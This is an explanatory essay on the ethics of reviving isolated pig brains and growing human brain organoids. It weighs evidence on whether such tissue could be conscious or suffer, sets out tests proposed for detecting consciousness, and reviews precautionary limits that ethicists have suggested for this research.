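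| Function | How the team tested it | Result in the BrainEx brains |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | Ultrasound, scans and microscopy | Fluid reached even the smallest vessels |
| Response of blood vessels | A drug that widens arteries | Blood flow increased |
| Immune response | An injection that provokes inflammation | The tissue released inflammatory molecules |
| Metabolism | Comparison of fluid entering and leaving | The brain used oxygen and glucose and produced carbon dioxide |
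| Individual neurons | Electrical recordings from slices of tissue | Neurons could fire and received signals from other neurons |
| Coordinated activity | Electrodes on the surface of the cortex | None at any time |

The last two rows seem to conflict, because neurons in the slices could still fire while the whole brain was silent. The blood substitute contained drugs that block neuronal activity, and the researchers washed them out when they prepared the slices. They say this may explain the difference. Four hours without blood may also have damaged the brain too badly for its neurons to work together. The study could not separate these explanations, and the slice recordings came from only five neurons in three brains. The flat recordings are therefore good evidence that these brains were not aware during the six hours, but much weaker evidence that a brain in this condition could never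 become aware.

The researchers kept general anaesthetics at hand and planned to use them, or to cool the brain, if coordinated activity appeared. This plan was sensible because it tied a measurable warning sign to an immediate response, but it was a limit the researchers set for themselves. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that everyone involved had agreed beforehand not to pursue experiments with revived brain-wide activity until there were clear ethical standards and institutional oversight.

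### Was the pig still alive?

Yale's animal research committee did not have to review the experiment. The researchers consulted the committee and bioethicists, and the rules were judged not to apply because the study used no live animals. The Animal Welfare Act did not apply either, because it excludes livestock raised for food. A university health and safety committee did approve the work.

Vrselja and colleagues also point out that no pig died for their research, which they present as in the spirit of the 3Rs. This is a good answer to concerns about killing the animals, but it doesn't address what might happen in the brain afterward, which would be the same whether the pig had died for food or for science.

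Under Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, an animal counts as living until "the permanent cessation of circulation or the destruction of its brain". BrainEx is designed to preserve the brain, so the pig is legally dead only if its circulation has permanently ceased.

Doctors who work on organ donation have had to define "permanent" carefully. According to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, consciousness and the brain's electrical activity disappear within 30 seconds of an abrupt loss of circulation, and the loss of function is permanent if oxygenated blood does not return. Here "permanent" means that function will not return, which is a weaker claim than saying that it cannot be restored. A slaughtered pig normally meets this standard within minutes. But Sestan's group restarted circulation, at least in the brain, so someone could argue that circulation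 had never permanently ceased and that the pig had been legally alive all along.

That reading has the strange result that, of two pigs' heads lying side by side on ice, one would belong to a living animal only because a laboratory was going to collect it. "Circulation" more naturally means the circulation of the whole animal, which ends for good when a slaughterhouse bleeds the pig and removes its head. The survival of some cells does not change this. *Clarifying the paradigm for the ethics of donation and transplantation* notes that scientists can grow brain cells taken up to eight hours after death, and nobody thinks the person they came from is still alive. A British court would probably conclude that the pig was dead and that its brain was not an animal.

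For the brains in the 2019 study, this would be a reasonable result, since there was little sign that they could suffer. But the result would be the same if coordinated activity returned and continued for days. The Act's definition of life suits a laboratory that needs to confirm a mouse is dead, but it is a poor test for an isolated brain because it does not depend on whether the brain is working again. Parliament could fix this by covering any vertebrate brain that shows coordinated activity, in or out of a body. Ordinary slaughterhouse tissue would remain outside the law.

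### Longer experiments and human brains

Other scientists have set out to preserve the kind of activity that the BrainEx team was ready to suppress. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, used an external pump to control the brain's circulation and keep the brain functioning. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes isolated brains that received whole blood, in some cases with a liver connected to the same circuit. The researchers hoped to protect electrical activity in the cortex, among other things. That aim is reasonable for research on recovery from cardiac arrest, but it means that these experiments are not designed to keep the brain electrically silent.

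Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, argue that brains kept active after death pose a greater risk of consciousness than organoids do. A pig's brain was conscious before the pig died. It has regions and connections that an organoid lacks, and they developed through a lifetime of seeing, hearing and moving. The isolated brain no longer receives signals from the senses, but Long and Resnik doubt that a developed brain needs them to be conscious. They accept that the main theories of consciousness suggest the brains in the 2019 experiment were not aware. But they are concerned because doctors have been wrong before about whether patients with severe brain injuries or under anaesthesia were conscious.

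Long and Resnik recommend anaesthetics to prevent any experience, surgery on the cingulate cortex to prevent pain, and possibly opioids to prevent boredom or loneliness. The comparison with organoids is convincing, but some of the precautions are better than others. An anaesthetic is cheap and makes sense whenever it would not spoil the results. If it works, the other two measures are unnecessary. The surgery would also damage the organ researchers want to study. Long and Resnik would leave the details to institutional review boards, but under the main American rule these boards protect living people, so they would not normally review experiments on a pig's brain or a dead donor's.

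This matters more now that the method is used on human brains. The company Bexorg grew out of the Yale research. According to BioCentury's *Bexorg* (2025), its founders turned to whole human brains because they think cultured tissue is too simple, and animal tests too unreliable, to show which drugs will work in people.

The donors are legally dead. Most American states recognise death when circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, even if some brain cells later recover. But the experiments are getting longer. Bexorg's already run for 24 hours, four times as long as the pig study, and the company is aiming for two weeks. Vrselja and colleagues warned that only longer experiments could show whether coordinated activity would return. They also cited research in which the brain's electrical activity took longer to reappear after a longer interruption of blood flow. The lack of coordinated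 activity during the six-hour pig study is therefore little evidence that none would appear in the second week.

Many useful experiments do not need coordinated brain activity. A company can measure whether a drug reaches its target, or how cells break it down, in a brain without such activity. Epilepsy treatments would be harder to study this way, because the disease consists of abnormal firing across networks of neurons. A company that wanted to test one would have a commercial reason to let the neurons communicate, which would remove the safeguard that made the original experiment easiest to defend.

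## Can neural tissue in a dish feel anything?

Reviving a dead pig's brain raises the worry that consciousness might return, because that brain supported a conscious animal until the pig died. An organoid grown in a dish has never been part of a feeling animal, so any feeling it had would be new, and nobody could ask the tissue about it or watch how it behaved. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) compares this with the problem of a neurologist whose brain-injured patient doesn't respond to anything. The neurologist can look for the brain processes that a good theory links to consciousness. But she also knows that her patient was once conscious, and some patients recover and describe what they noticed, which no organoid will do.

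Most of this research concerns consciousness (having any experience at all) rather than sentience. Tissue must be conscious to suffer, but it could in principle be conscious without suffering, for example if it experienced only something like a flicker of light.

### Reasons to doubt that today's organoids feel

The best reason to doubt that neural tissue in a dish can feel anything is that it lacks the normal connections between thalamus and cortex. In a mammal, activity circulates between the two in loops, and damage to the thalamus on both sides can leave a person unconscious. Researchers can fuse a cortical organoid with a thalamic one, and nerve fibres then grow between them, but nobody has reproduced the orderly loops found in a living brain.

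The cells in brain organoids, however, are realistic. *Bioengineered human brain organoids and organ-on-chip platforms for exposure-aware assessment*, a review, describes a study of 166,242 cells from 21 organoids, in which 95% of the organoids produced a very similar range of cortical cell types and the cells developed much as they do in a human fetus. According to the review, organoids resemble the whole brain far less in their organisation.

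An organoid also has no body to look after. Pain makes an animal pull away from danger and protect a wound, and hunger makes it eat. A technician feeds the organoid, which can do nothing about its own condition, so feelings would be useless to it. This makes feelings less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the cells follow a developmental programme that evolved in animals with bodies. Such programmes often build things before they are needed, as when a fetus grows lungs months before it can breathe.

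The lack of sense organs is weaker evidence against feeling in organoids than it first appears. In *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, the philosopher Andrea Lavazza notes that organoids cannot receive signals from the senses, which some definitions of consciousness require. The bioethicist Lomax Boyd replies that tissue with the right internal wiring for pain would need no outside signal, since people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Such cases show that pain doesn't always need a current signal from the body. But most people with phantom pain once had the limb, and their brains developed with signals from it, while an organoid develops without signals from a body.

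The lack of a blood supply keeps organoids small, but blood vessels have no known role in producing feeling. Scientists are also trying to give organoids a blood supply, and those grafted into rats already have one. Once organoids are bigger, people will no longer be able to dismiss the question of feeling by pointing to small size or poor circulation.

### Brain waves, long lives and small brains

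An experiment in Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California San Diego did the most to raise this question. In August 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues reported in *Cell Stem Cell* that their cortical organoids produced coordinated waves of electrical activity. The activity grew stronger and more varied over the ten months or so that they kept the tissue on electrodes.

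The researchers then trained a program on brain recordings from 39 premature infants to estimate an infant's age from features such as the timing of bursts and the quiet periods between them. When they gave it the same features from organoids, its estimates roughly followed the real age of the older ones. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, the waves continued for months until the team ended the experiment. The article also describes coordinated activity across the whole brain as one property of a conscious brain.

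Bursts of activity separated by silence also occur in many unconscious brains, including those of adults under very deep anaesthesia. The study compared organoids with premature infants using only features that both kinds of recording could supply. Electrodes on a baby's scalp pick up activity from much of the brain, while those under an organoid pick up activity from a few millimetres of tissue. Scientists also disagree about whether very premature infants are conscious. The study is good evidence that organoid networks mature on a roughly human timetable, but it provides little evidence about whether they can feel.

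Later work makes the waves less surprising. UC Santa Cruz (2025) described recordings of single neurons in organoids during the first few months of growth, long before a human brain could process complex sights or sounds. The neurons fired in structured patterns similar to the background activity of a developed brain, so tissue can organise its activity without any experience of the world. This weakens the assumption that an organoid without senses could produce only noise. It also means that such tissue fires in structured patterns by default, so these patterns alone can't count as a sign of feeling.

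Organoids also live much longer than most people expected. In August 2026 Paola Arlotta of Harvard University and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had kept organoids alive for five years. The previous record was 694 days, according to *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026). The team grew 34 organoids and sequenced their RNA every six months to see which genes were active. The pattern of gene activity, a marker of biological age, closely matched the time the tissue had spent in the dish. Arlotta said the organoids had continued to change and mature.

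This means we can no longer assume that an organoid stops developing at the level of a fetus. But researchers can learn much more from gene activity about the state of a cell than about what a network of cells can do. A neuron in a five-year-old organoid could have the chemistry of a child's neuron but connections nothing like those in a child's brain.

Bees may be able to feel, so small size is a poor reason to dismiss the possibility that organoids can. The evidence for bees, however, comes from their behaviour. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found in 2022 that bumblebees avoided uncomfortably hot feeders when an equally sweet cool one was available, but accepted the heat for sweeter sugar water. A simple reflex would not adjust in this way. The result suggests that bees weigh something unpleasant against something they want, although it doesn't prove that the heat hurts. Organoids have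 no behaviour that could provide similar evidence.

### The assembloid that models a pain pathway

Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford built the four-part assembloid described earlier, which runs from sensory neurons to the cortex. Of all the tissue now grown in dishes, it most resembles something capable of suffering. The team traced its connections with a modified virus that passes between linked neurons, and watched signals move through the chain using a marker that glows when a neuron is active.

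They then added capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn. The sensory neurons reacted, and a coordinated response followed in the other parts. The group also tested a gene for a channel that sensory neurons use to fire. People born without a working copy cannot feel pain, and losing it disrupted the synchronised activity of the assembloid's four parts. A variant that causes extreme pain in patients made the activity excessively synchronised. These results suggest that the model captures something relevant to human pain.

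A signal in this pathway isn't pain. Scientists call the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli "nociception", and it often occurs without any feeling. During surgery under general anaesthesia, a patient's nerves detect the cut and the spinal cord responds, but the patient feels nothing. People can also sense the location and intensity of a painful stimulus without finding it unpleasant. Some patients with brain damage can say where a pinprick is and how sharp it is, but don't mind it. The assembloid models a route that carries information about a stimulus to the cortex, but it has nothing that corresponds to the larger network that makes such information unpleasant.

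Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told KIOS that the assembloid lacks the circuitry to feel pain. Scientists disagree about which circuitry pain requires, but the main candidates include either much more of the cortex or parts of the brainstem, and this assembloid has neither. Charo's conclusion is therefore well supported, though it would be less secure for a version with a fifth organoid that modelled the brainstem.

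### What theories of consciousness imply for tissue

Scientists have several theories of what makes a brain process conscious. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) compares these theories and includes contributions from leading supporters. The theories draw mainly on studies of adults who can report what they experience. Researchers applying them to an organoid would look at different features of the tissue depending on the theory they used.

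According to *global workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. To test for consciousness, a supporter of the theory would look for a signal that suddenly spreads across distant regions and then sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's main developers, describe it as purely computational, so on their account, whether tissue is conscious depends on how it handles information. Current organoids have very few specialised systems that could share information.

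Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. The theory doesn't require the system to perform any task, so a small, densely connected organoid might have a trace of experience even if it couldn't learn anything. Researchers can't calculate the exact degree of integration for real tissue, so they use a rough substitute, the Perturbational Complexity Index.

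*Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes how the index works. A magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the disturbance spreads. Researchers convert the recording into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and calculate how far a computer can compress it. They adjust the result for the proportion of ones, so that a response doesn't score higher just because it is stronger. The grid compresses well if the response stays in one spot or if the whole cortex reacts in unison. The index is high only when the response is both widespread and varied, as it is in people who are awake or dreaming. An electrical pulse could replace the magnetic one in an organoid, but the cut-off between conscious and unconscious comes from measurements of whole human brains, and nobody knows where it would lie for four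 millimetres of tissue.

*Higher-order theories* hold that a brain state is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. A supporter would look in the tissue for one group of neurons that monitors another, perhaps by tracking how reliable the other group's signals are. This condition is demanding, and critics object that it might exclude human infants and many animals.

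Other scientists tie feeling to older parts of the brain. Marshall Devor and Mark Baron propose that circuits in the brainstem generate the basic capacity to feel, while the cortex supplies most of the detail, according to ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026). Their first evidence is that stimulating the cortex almost never causes pain, whereas stimulating the visual cortex of an awake patient produces flashes of light. The main exception is the insula, a buried region of the cortex, but even there one study produced pain at only 8 of 313 sites. Ralls's *Where does consciousness begin?* reports that Devor's team also injected an anaesthetic into rats' brains 828 times, and the animals lost consciousness only when the drug reached one small part of the brainstem.

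The rat results are also consistent with the brainstem keeping the cortex active without producing any feeling itself. This makes it harder to explain why stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain, but pain might depend on several cortical areas working together, so that a single electrode rarely produces it. Devor and Baron present their view as a hypothesis. It still matters for organoids because almost all public concern is about cortical tissue, while laboratories also grow organoids that model the brainstem. According to Undark, Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University is one of them.

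A related view connects feeling with bodily regulation. On this account, feelings such as hunger and breathlessness are the way an animal senses its body's condition and needs. A supporter would doubt that an organoid in a dish feels anything, because it has nothing to keep within safe limits.

| View | What a supporter would look for in tissue | The existing system that comes nearest |
|---|---|---|
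| Global workspace | Signals that spread suddenly between specialised regions and persist | Assembloids with both thalamus and cortex |
| Integrated information | Dense two-way connections that make the tissue act as a whole | Large cortical organoids |
| Higher-order | Neurons that represent the state of other neurons | None is close |
| Brainstem | Working circuits like those of the upper brainstem | Brainstem organoids |
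| Bodily regulation | Tissue that helps to keep a body alive | None in a dish |

The right-hand column shows why it would be hard to avoid the risk by keeping organoids below some level of complexity. A laboratory could make an assembloid less like a global workspace by removing its thalamus, but this would not reassure someone who believes the brainstem produces feeling.

Experiments have not yet shown which of the theories is correct. *Rethinking Consciousness* (idw, 2025) describes a test in which supporters of the global workspace and integrated information theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex, which the team didn't find. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which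 was mostly absent. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar test in monkeys and mice. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) describes understanding the physical basis of consciousness as still a substantial challenge. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that an organoid can or cannot feel on the basis of one theory.

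### The tests proposed by Melloni and Dehaene

In an article published in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026, Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed a way to test the tissue directly. Melloni doesn't think that current organoids are conscious, but she considers it possible that future ones will be, according to Weiler's report for the university, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (2026).

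The proposal adapts an experiment on hearing. Suppose a person hears the syllables "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" again and again. The brain registers the change at the last syllable even if the person isn't paying attention. After enough repetitions, the person also learns the rule that "bu" follows four "ba"s. If the next sequence is "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", every syllable matches the one before, but the sequence as a whole breaks the rule. To detect this, the brain must remember the pattern and compare the new sequence with it. When a person's brain shows a late, widespread response to the broken rule, the person has usually noticed it.

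An organoid can't hear, so Melloni and Dehaene would use electrical pulses. 5-tv.ru's *Neuron*, a Russian news report on the article, says that there are eight tests, which require increasingly complex processing. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers deliver a sequence of pulses to the organoid. For example, they might stimulate one spot four times and then a second spot once.
2. They repeat the sequence until the tissue has had a chance to learn it.
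3. They change the sequence, perhaps by stimulating the first spot all five times, or leave out an expected pulse.
4. They record the tissue's electrical activity and check whether it differs from the response to the usual sequence.

A new pulse might produce a response only because it reaches fresh neurons, while those that received the earlier pulses have tired. A missing pulse is more informative because it gives the neurons nothing to react to at that moment, so any response must come from something the earlier pulses left in the tissue.

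Experiments on people include a further control that would be valuable here. Researchers make "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba" the usual sequence in one session and the rare one in another. If the brain responds differently to the same sounds in the two sessions, the difference must come from what it has learned to expect. Swapping the usual and rare sequences would also work with pulses.

### What a pass and a fail would show

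Passing only the simplest tests would show that an organoid's neurons adapt to repetition, as neurons do almost everywhere. A response to a broken rule after the control described above would be more interesting, because the tissue would have stored a pattern and detected a departure from it. The news report draws the suitably modest conclusion that success on several tests could justify further study of the organoid's cognitive abilities.

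Even a response to a missing pulse doesn't require consciousness. In 2007 Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and colleagues showed pieces of salamander and mouse retina a regular series of flashes. When the series stopped, some cells fired at about the time the next flash would have come. Few people would conclude that a piece of retina is conscious. Harder tests would have to involve tasks the retina can't do, such as keeping a rule in memory across long gaps or combining signals from several regions.

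Better experiments also won't close one gap between people and organoids. Scientists associate the late brain response with consciousness because people who show it can usually report the pattern. If the response always accompanies experience, an organoid that produced a similar one would have experience too. But the response may accompany experience only in a complete brain.

A fail would be even harder to interpret. The organoid might be too young, the electrodes might be in the wrong place, or the tissue might need thousands more repetitions. People can also fail while having vivid experiences. Mélanie Strauss, Dehaene and colleagues found in 2015 that the brain's response to a broken rule disappeared during sleep, including the stage in which people dream most vividly. Dreamers still score highly on the Perturbational Complexity Index, so a dreaming person would fail one test for consciousness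 and correctly pass another.

These difficulties affect the whole field. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) concludes that most tests proposed in recent years are of limited use, and that no test exists for many of the groups that need one most. The Melloni–Dehaene tests are still worth doing because they would replace arguments about neuron counts with measurements that different laboratories could compare. They would also give scientists an early warning if organoids began to pass harder tests each year. They would be much less suitable for certifying that a particular organoid feels nothing.

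### Would the tests detect suffering?

The most serious objection is that the tests measure the wrong abilities. They detect processing that accompanies awareness in human adults, especially memory for patterns and sensitivity to surprise, but suffering may require neither. Someone with a severe headache doesn't have to learn a rule to feel pain, and the headache hurts even if she expected it.

If Devor and Baron are right, a brainstem organoid with the relevant circuits might have a crude unpleasant feeling and still fail every test of pattern learning, while a cortical organoid might pass them all and feel nothing because it lacks the part of the brain that turns information into experience. Supporters of workspace theory would reply that an unpleasant signal must also become widely available before anyone consciously suffers from it, so evidence of such processing would be relevant to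 pain. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes workspace theory, which the tests were meant to help apply.

Researchers could reduce the problem by adding tests that bear more directly on whether something feels good or bad. In the assembloid that models a pain pathway, for instance, they could check whether capsaicin causes a lasting change in how the tissue responds to other signals, and whether a drug that relieves the unpleasantness of pain in people reverses that change. Such a result would be better evidence than the first burst of activity, but not proof, because injured nerves can stay oversensitive even in an anaesthetised animal. The bumblebees provided stronger evidence because they could choose between feeders. Neural tissue could provide comparable evidence only if researchers gave it a way to affect what happened to it next, as they do when they connect neurons to a game.

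## What limits on neural tissue research have been proposed?

No test can yet show whether a piece of neural tissue feels anything, and regulators may have to act before one exists. Under the *precautionary principle*, when serious harm is a credible possibility, proportionate protection should not wait for certainty. Ethicists base most of their proposed limits for organoids on this principle, but they disagree about how much evidence should trigger protection and how strict that protection should be. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that there is no shared understanding of where the red lines should lie.

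### Review from the stage of a 20-week fetus

In 2019 the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed that organoids should receive animal-style protection once they reach a certain stage of development. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tissue that has no experiences cannot suffer, so the ordinary rules for human tissue are enough for it.
2. Some estimates place the start of consciousness in a human fetus at around 25 weeks of pregnancy, but it could be as early as 20.
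3. An organoid less developed than the brain of a 20-week fetus is therefore very unlikely to be conscious.
4. Beyond that stage consciousness is plausible, and neglecting a conscious being would be worse than protecting tissue that feels nothing.
5. Researchers should therefore treat organoids beyond that stage as if they might be conscious.

Koplin and Savulescu would require research on organoids that might be conscious to pass a harm–benefit analysis that counts harm to the organoids. Researchers would have to apply the 3Rs to the organoids and use ones with no more capacity for suffering than the work requires. They could cause severe, lasting suffering only for a critically important purpose. Koplin and Savulescu propose stricter conditions for organoids that might develop advanced abilities such as self-awareness. Researchers would have to screen for these abilities and meet any needs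 that came with them, perhaps including a need for company.

Koplin and Savulescu would still allow some harmful research on conscious organoids, because most people accept some harmful research on mice, which are conscious too. Hank Greely similarly writes in Undark that Americans allow research that causes mice pain but regulate it, whereas organoids have no regulator.

Birch and Browning (2021), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, reject the 20-week line. They cite a suggestion that caution should begin at 12 weeks, when the first nerve fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a layer beneath the developing cortex. But they don't want a 12-week line either. Nobody knows when human fetuses begin to feel, because scientists can do very little research on them, and Birch and Browning think it a mistake to judge organoids by such an uncertain standard.

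The comparison is also impractical because a committee couldn't match an organoid to a week of pregnancy. A fetus's brain develops as a whole, but an organoid may have cortical cells like those of a 20-week fetus and no brainstem. Koplin and Savulescu's conditions for research are sensible, but they need a different test for when they apply.

### Birch's sentience candidates

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led a review of the evidence for sentience in octopuses and crabs, which the British government commissioned while preparing its 2022 law on animal sentience. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) extends the same approach to organoids and other uncertain cases.

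Birch calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. He calls a system an *investigation priority* if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly change that, as with nematode worms. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

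Birch considers a possibility realistic if at least one reasonable, evidence-based theory supports it. The theories he counts as reasonable range from those that say only primates can feel to those that say insects can too. He excludes the ideas that a spinal cord could feel by itself and that feeling requires language. He also excludes the full version of integrated information theory, which he says would imply that even a kidney organoid is conscious.

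Supporters of that theory will think the last exclusion is hasty. But Birch points out that they have not yet explained what makes an experience good or bad, so even someone who believed kidney organoids were conscious would not know how to treat them better. The organoids would therefore fail his second condition.

Becoming a sentience candidate does not bring a fixed set of rights. It creates a duty to consider which precautions would be proportionate and to reach a decision instead of postponing it forever. Birch proposes four tests of proportionality, which a laboratory could apply to a plan to give its organoids an anaesthetic:

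- *Permissibility in principle*: does the measure conflict with a value that people are unwilling to give up? An anaesthetic probably doesn't.
- *Adequacy*: would it reduce the risk enough? A drug that blocked movement but not feeling would fail.
- *Reasonable necessity*: does it go further than it needs to? Constant anaesthesia might be excessive if only one hour of the experiment carried a risk.
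- *Consistency*: does it fit the way society treats similar risks, such as the risk of pain in a mouse?

Birch would give these questions to a citizens' panel that hears from experts, because the answers depend on values as well as science. This is reasonable for national policy, but a panel cannot meet for every experiment, so someone must turn its conclusions into rules that a local committee can apply.

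### The brainstem rule

*When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) proposes treating an organoid of any size as a sentience candidate if it has, or has connected itself to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The brainstem could come from an animal, or an artificial device could do the same job.

He first notes that people with very different theories agree that a human cannot feel once the brainstem has permanently stopped working, though they disagree about why. Some think the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, produces basic feelings by itself. Others think the cortex produces experience and the brainstem only switches it on. If the midbrain theory is right, a working brainstem might be enough for feeling even in a dish. He therefore counts an organoid with a working brainstem as a sentience candidate, because the midbrain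 theory is reasonable and one reasonable theory is enough.

The agreement about brain death supports this argument less than it seems to, because it shows only that people need a brainstem to feel, not that a brainstem is enough. The claim that it is enough depends on the midbrain theory, and Birch and Browning admit that the evidence for that theory is fairly weak. The argument is stronger for an assembloid that contains both brainstem and cortex. Someone who believes that the cortex produces experience should also worry about such an assembloid, because it would have a cortex and the system that switches the cortex on.

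Birch doesn't claim that every system that meets the rule can feel. He also doesn't claim that an organoid without a brainstem is safe, since it might become a sentience candidate in some other way. The rule is therefore little help to a laboratory with a large assembloid of thalamus and cortex.

In an earlier article, Birch and Browning proposed a lower threshold, under which Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act would cover organoids with a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate. Read literally, this would already include the four-part assembloid that models a pain pathway, because one part models the thalamus. The brainstem rule would not include it.

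The 2021 version seems better for deciding when a committee should review a project, because the committee can see in the research plan that a laboratory intends to add midbrain tissue. Sleep–wake cycles appear only after the laboratory has made the system, when it may be too late to ask whether it should have. The cycles would be more useful as a sign that staff must start taking precautions.

Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference also proposed "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review mandatory. Size should carry the least weight. Birch notes that the human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from trouble with movement.

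### Stricter proposals

Takuya Niikawa, Tsutomu Sawai and their colleagues would start protection much earlier. Sawai says in Neuroscience News' *The Ethics of Research on Conscious Artificial Brains* that scientists and philosophers cannot agree on whether something is conscious, so his team decided to assume that brain organoids are. This avoids any argument about thresholds, but general disagreement about consciousness is not evidence about whether a particular piece of tissue is conscious. The same reasoning would apply to slices of cortex surgically removed from patients, which neuroscientists have studied for years with little concern that they might suffer.

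Other proposals would restrict or ban certain kinds of organoid. A researcher in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* calls for limits on work that aims to create organoids that might approach consciousness-like states or feel pain. Birch considers a ban on particular kinds of organoid a serious option, either indefinitely or as a fixed-term moratorium. He argues that scientists can do a great deal of valuable work on simpler organoids, and thinks many people would reject even a small risk of creating sentient human embryos for experiments, whatever the benefits, and might feel the same about organoids. He opposes a general ban because it would give up the chance to replace animals in research.

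If an assembloid with a brainstem could replace an experiment on mice, even a narrow ban on such assembloids would mean choosing certain harm to mice over possible harm to the tissue. Birch sees this problem and suggests that governments should then also consider banning the animal experiment. Banning both would be consistent, but patients would lose the benefits of both kinds of research. A moratorium is easier to defend than an indefinite ban, provided that someone funds scientists to develop better tests for sentience while it lasts.

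Researchers could also design tissue without the structures that may be necessary for feeling. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that gene editing could limit an organoid's capacity for consciousness or prevent it from feeling pain. Under Birch's scheme, a committee would expect researchers to use an organoid without brainstem structures whenever one would be enough to answer their question. This limit would hardly hinder many studies. For instance, a laboratory studying how a virus kills cortical cells does not need midbrain tissue.

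The unease about making an animal unable to suffer doesn't apply to an organoid that could never feel, because nobody has lost anything. But scientists disagree about which part to leave out to prevent feeling. Leaving out brainstem tissue is probably the best single choice, though not a guarantee. It removes the midbrain, which one theory holds is the source of feeling, as well as the activating input that the cortex needs under most cortical theories.

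### Why embryos have a date and organoids don't

British law forbids keeping a human embryo in culture for more than 14 days, or after its primitive streak appears if that happens earlier. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. After it appears, an embryo can normally no longer split into twins, so some people think an individual exists from that point. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990.

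The 14-day limit on embryo research works because embryos develop in the same order and at nearly the same speed. The days are counted from fertilisation, so an inspector can check a laboratory's records without knowing anything about theories of consciousness. The limit also restricted little research when it was new, because scientists had no reliable way of keeping an embryo alive for two weeks.

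The 14-day limit on human embryo research was a compromise that people with different beliefs could accept and check, not a measure of when feeling begins. Birch treats human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, about three months into a pregnancy. He says Parliament could relax the limit considerably if its only purpose were to avoid research on beings that might be sentient. But he recognises that the dispute involves deep conflicts of values that have little to do with sentience.

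An organoid has a starting date too, but we can infer much less from its age. Six months of growth can produce cortex, spinal cord or brainstem, depending on the method, and researchers can also join parts of different ages into an assembloid. An age limit strict enough to stop a worrying assembloid after six months would also end five-year studies of simple cortical tissue, which may be valuable for research on slowly developing diseases. Age would work better as a prompt for review than as a limit. A committee could require a report after each year in culture, whatever the tissue, and then assess what it had become.

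### What does "possible" mean?

Some ethicists think that precaution has started too early. *Neural Organoids: How should we handle the Possibility of Sentience?*, published in April 2026 in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, argues that precautionary reasoning often depends on an ambiguity. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People who favour precaution say that if it is possible that organoids are sentient, researchers should protect them. They add that it is possible.
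2. "It is possible that" can mean "it is not impossible that" or "it is likely that".
3. The evidence about today's organoids supports only the claim that sentience is not impossible.
4. That is too weak to create a duty. It is not impossible that bacteria have feelings, and nobody protects bacteria.
5. The case for protection therefore works only if the meaning of "possible" changes halfway through.

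The paper concludes that restrictions should begin only when there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a given type of organoid can have good or bad experiences.

This is a fair criticism of Sawai's approach, which starts from the lack of agreement about consciousness in general. It also applies to Birch and Browning's 2021 article, which gives weight to any credible theory that current evidence cannot rule out, even if little evidence supports it. But it applies much less to Birch's later framework. People fit smoke alarms without thinking a fire is likely, so there is a wide range between "not impossible" and "likely". Birch's "realistic possibility" is within that range, as is the paper's own "non-trivial" likelihood.

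The remaining disagreement is partly about how many theories must support a warning. Birch considers one reasonable theory enough. The Cambridge paper would strengthen protection when warning signs, such as integrated circuits between thalamus and cortex, match the predictions of more than one theory. Requiring two theories would keep a single mistaken theory from determining the rules for a whole field. But if only the midbrain theory is correct, a brainstem organoid could suffer without meeting the requirement. Support from one credible theory should be enough for a committee to review a project, since a review is a small burden, but it would be reasonable to require more before banning the project.

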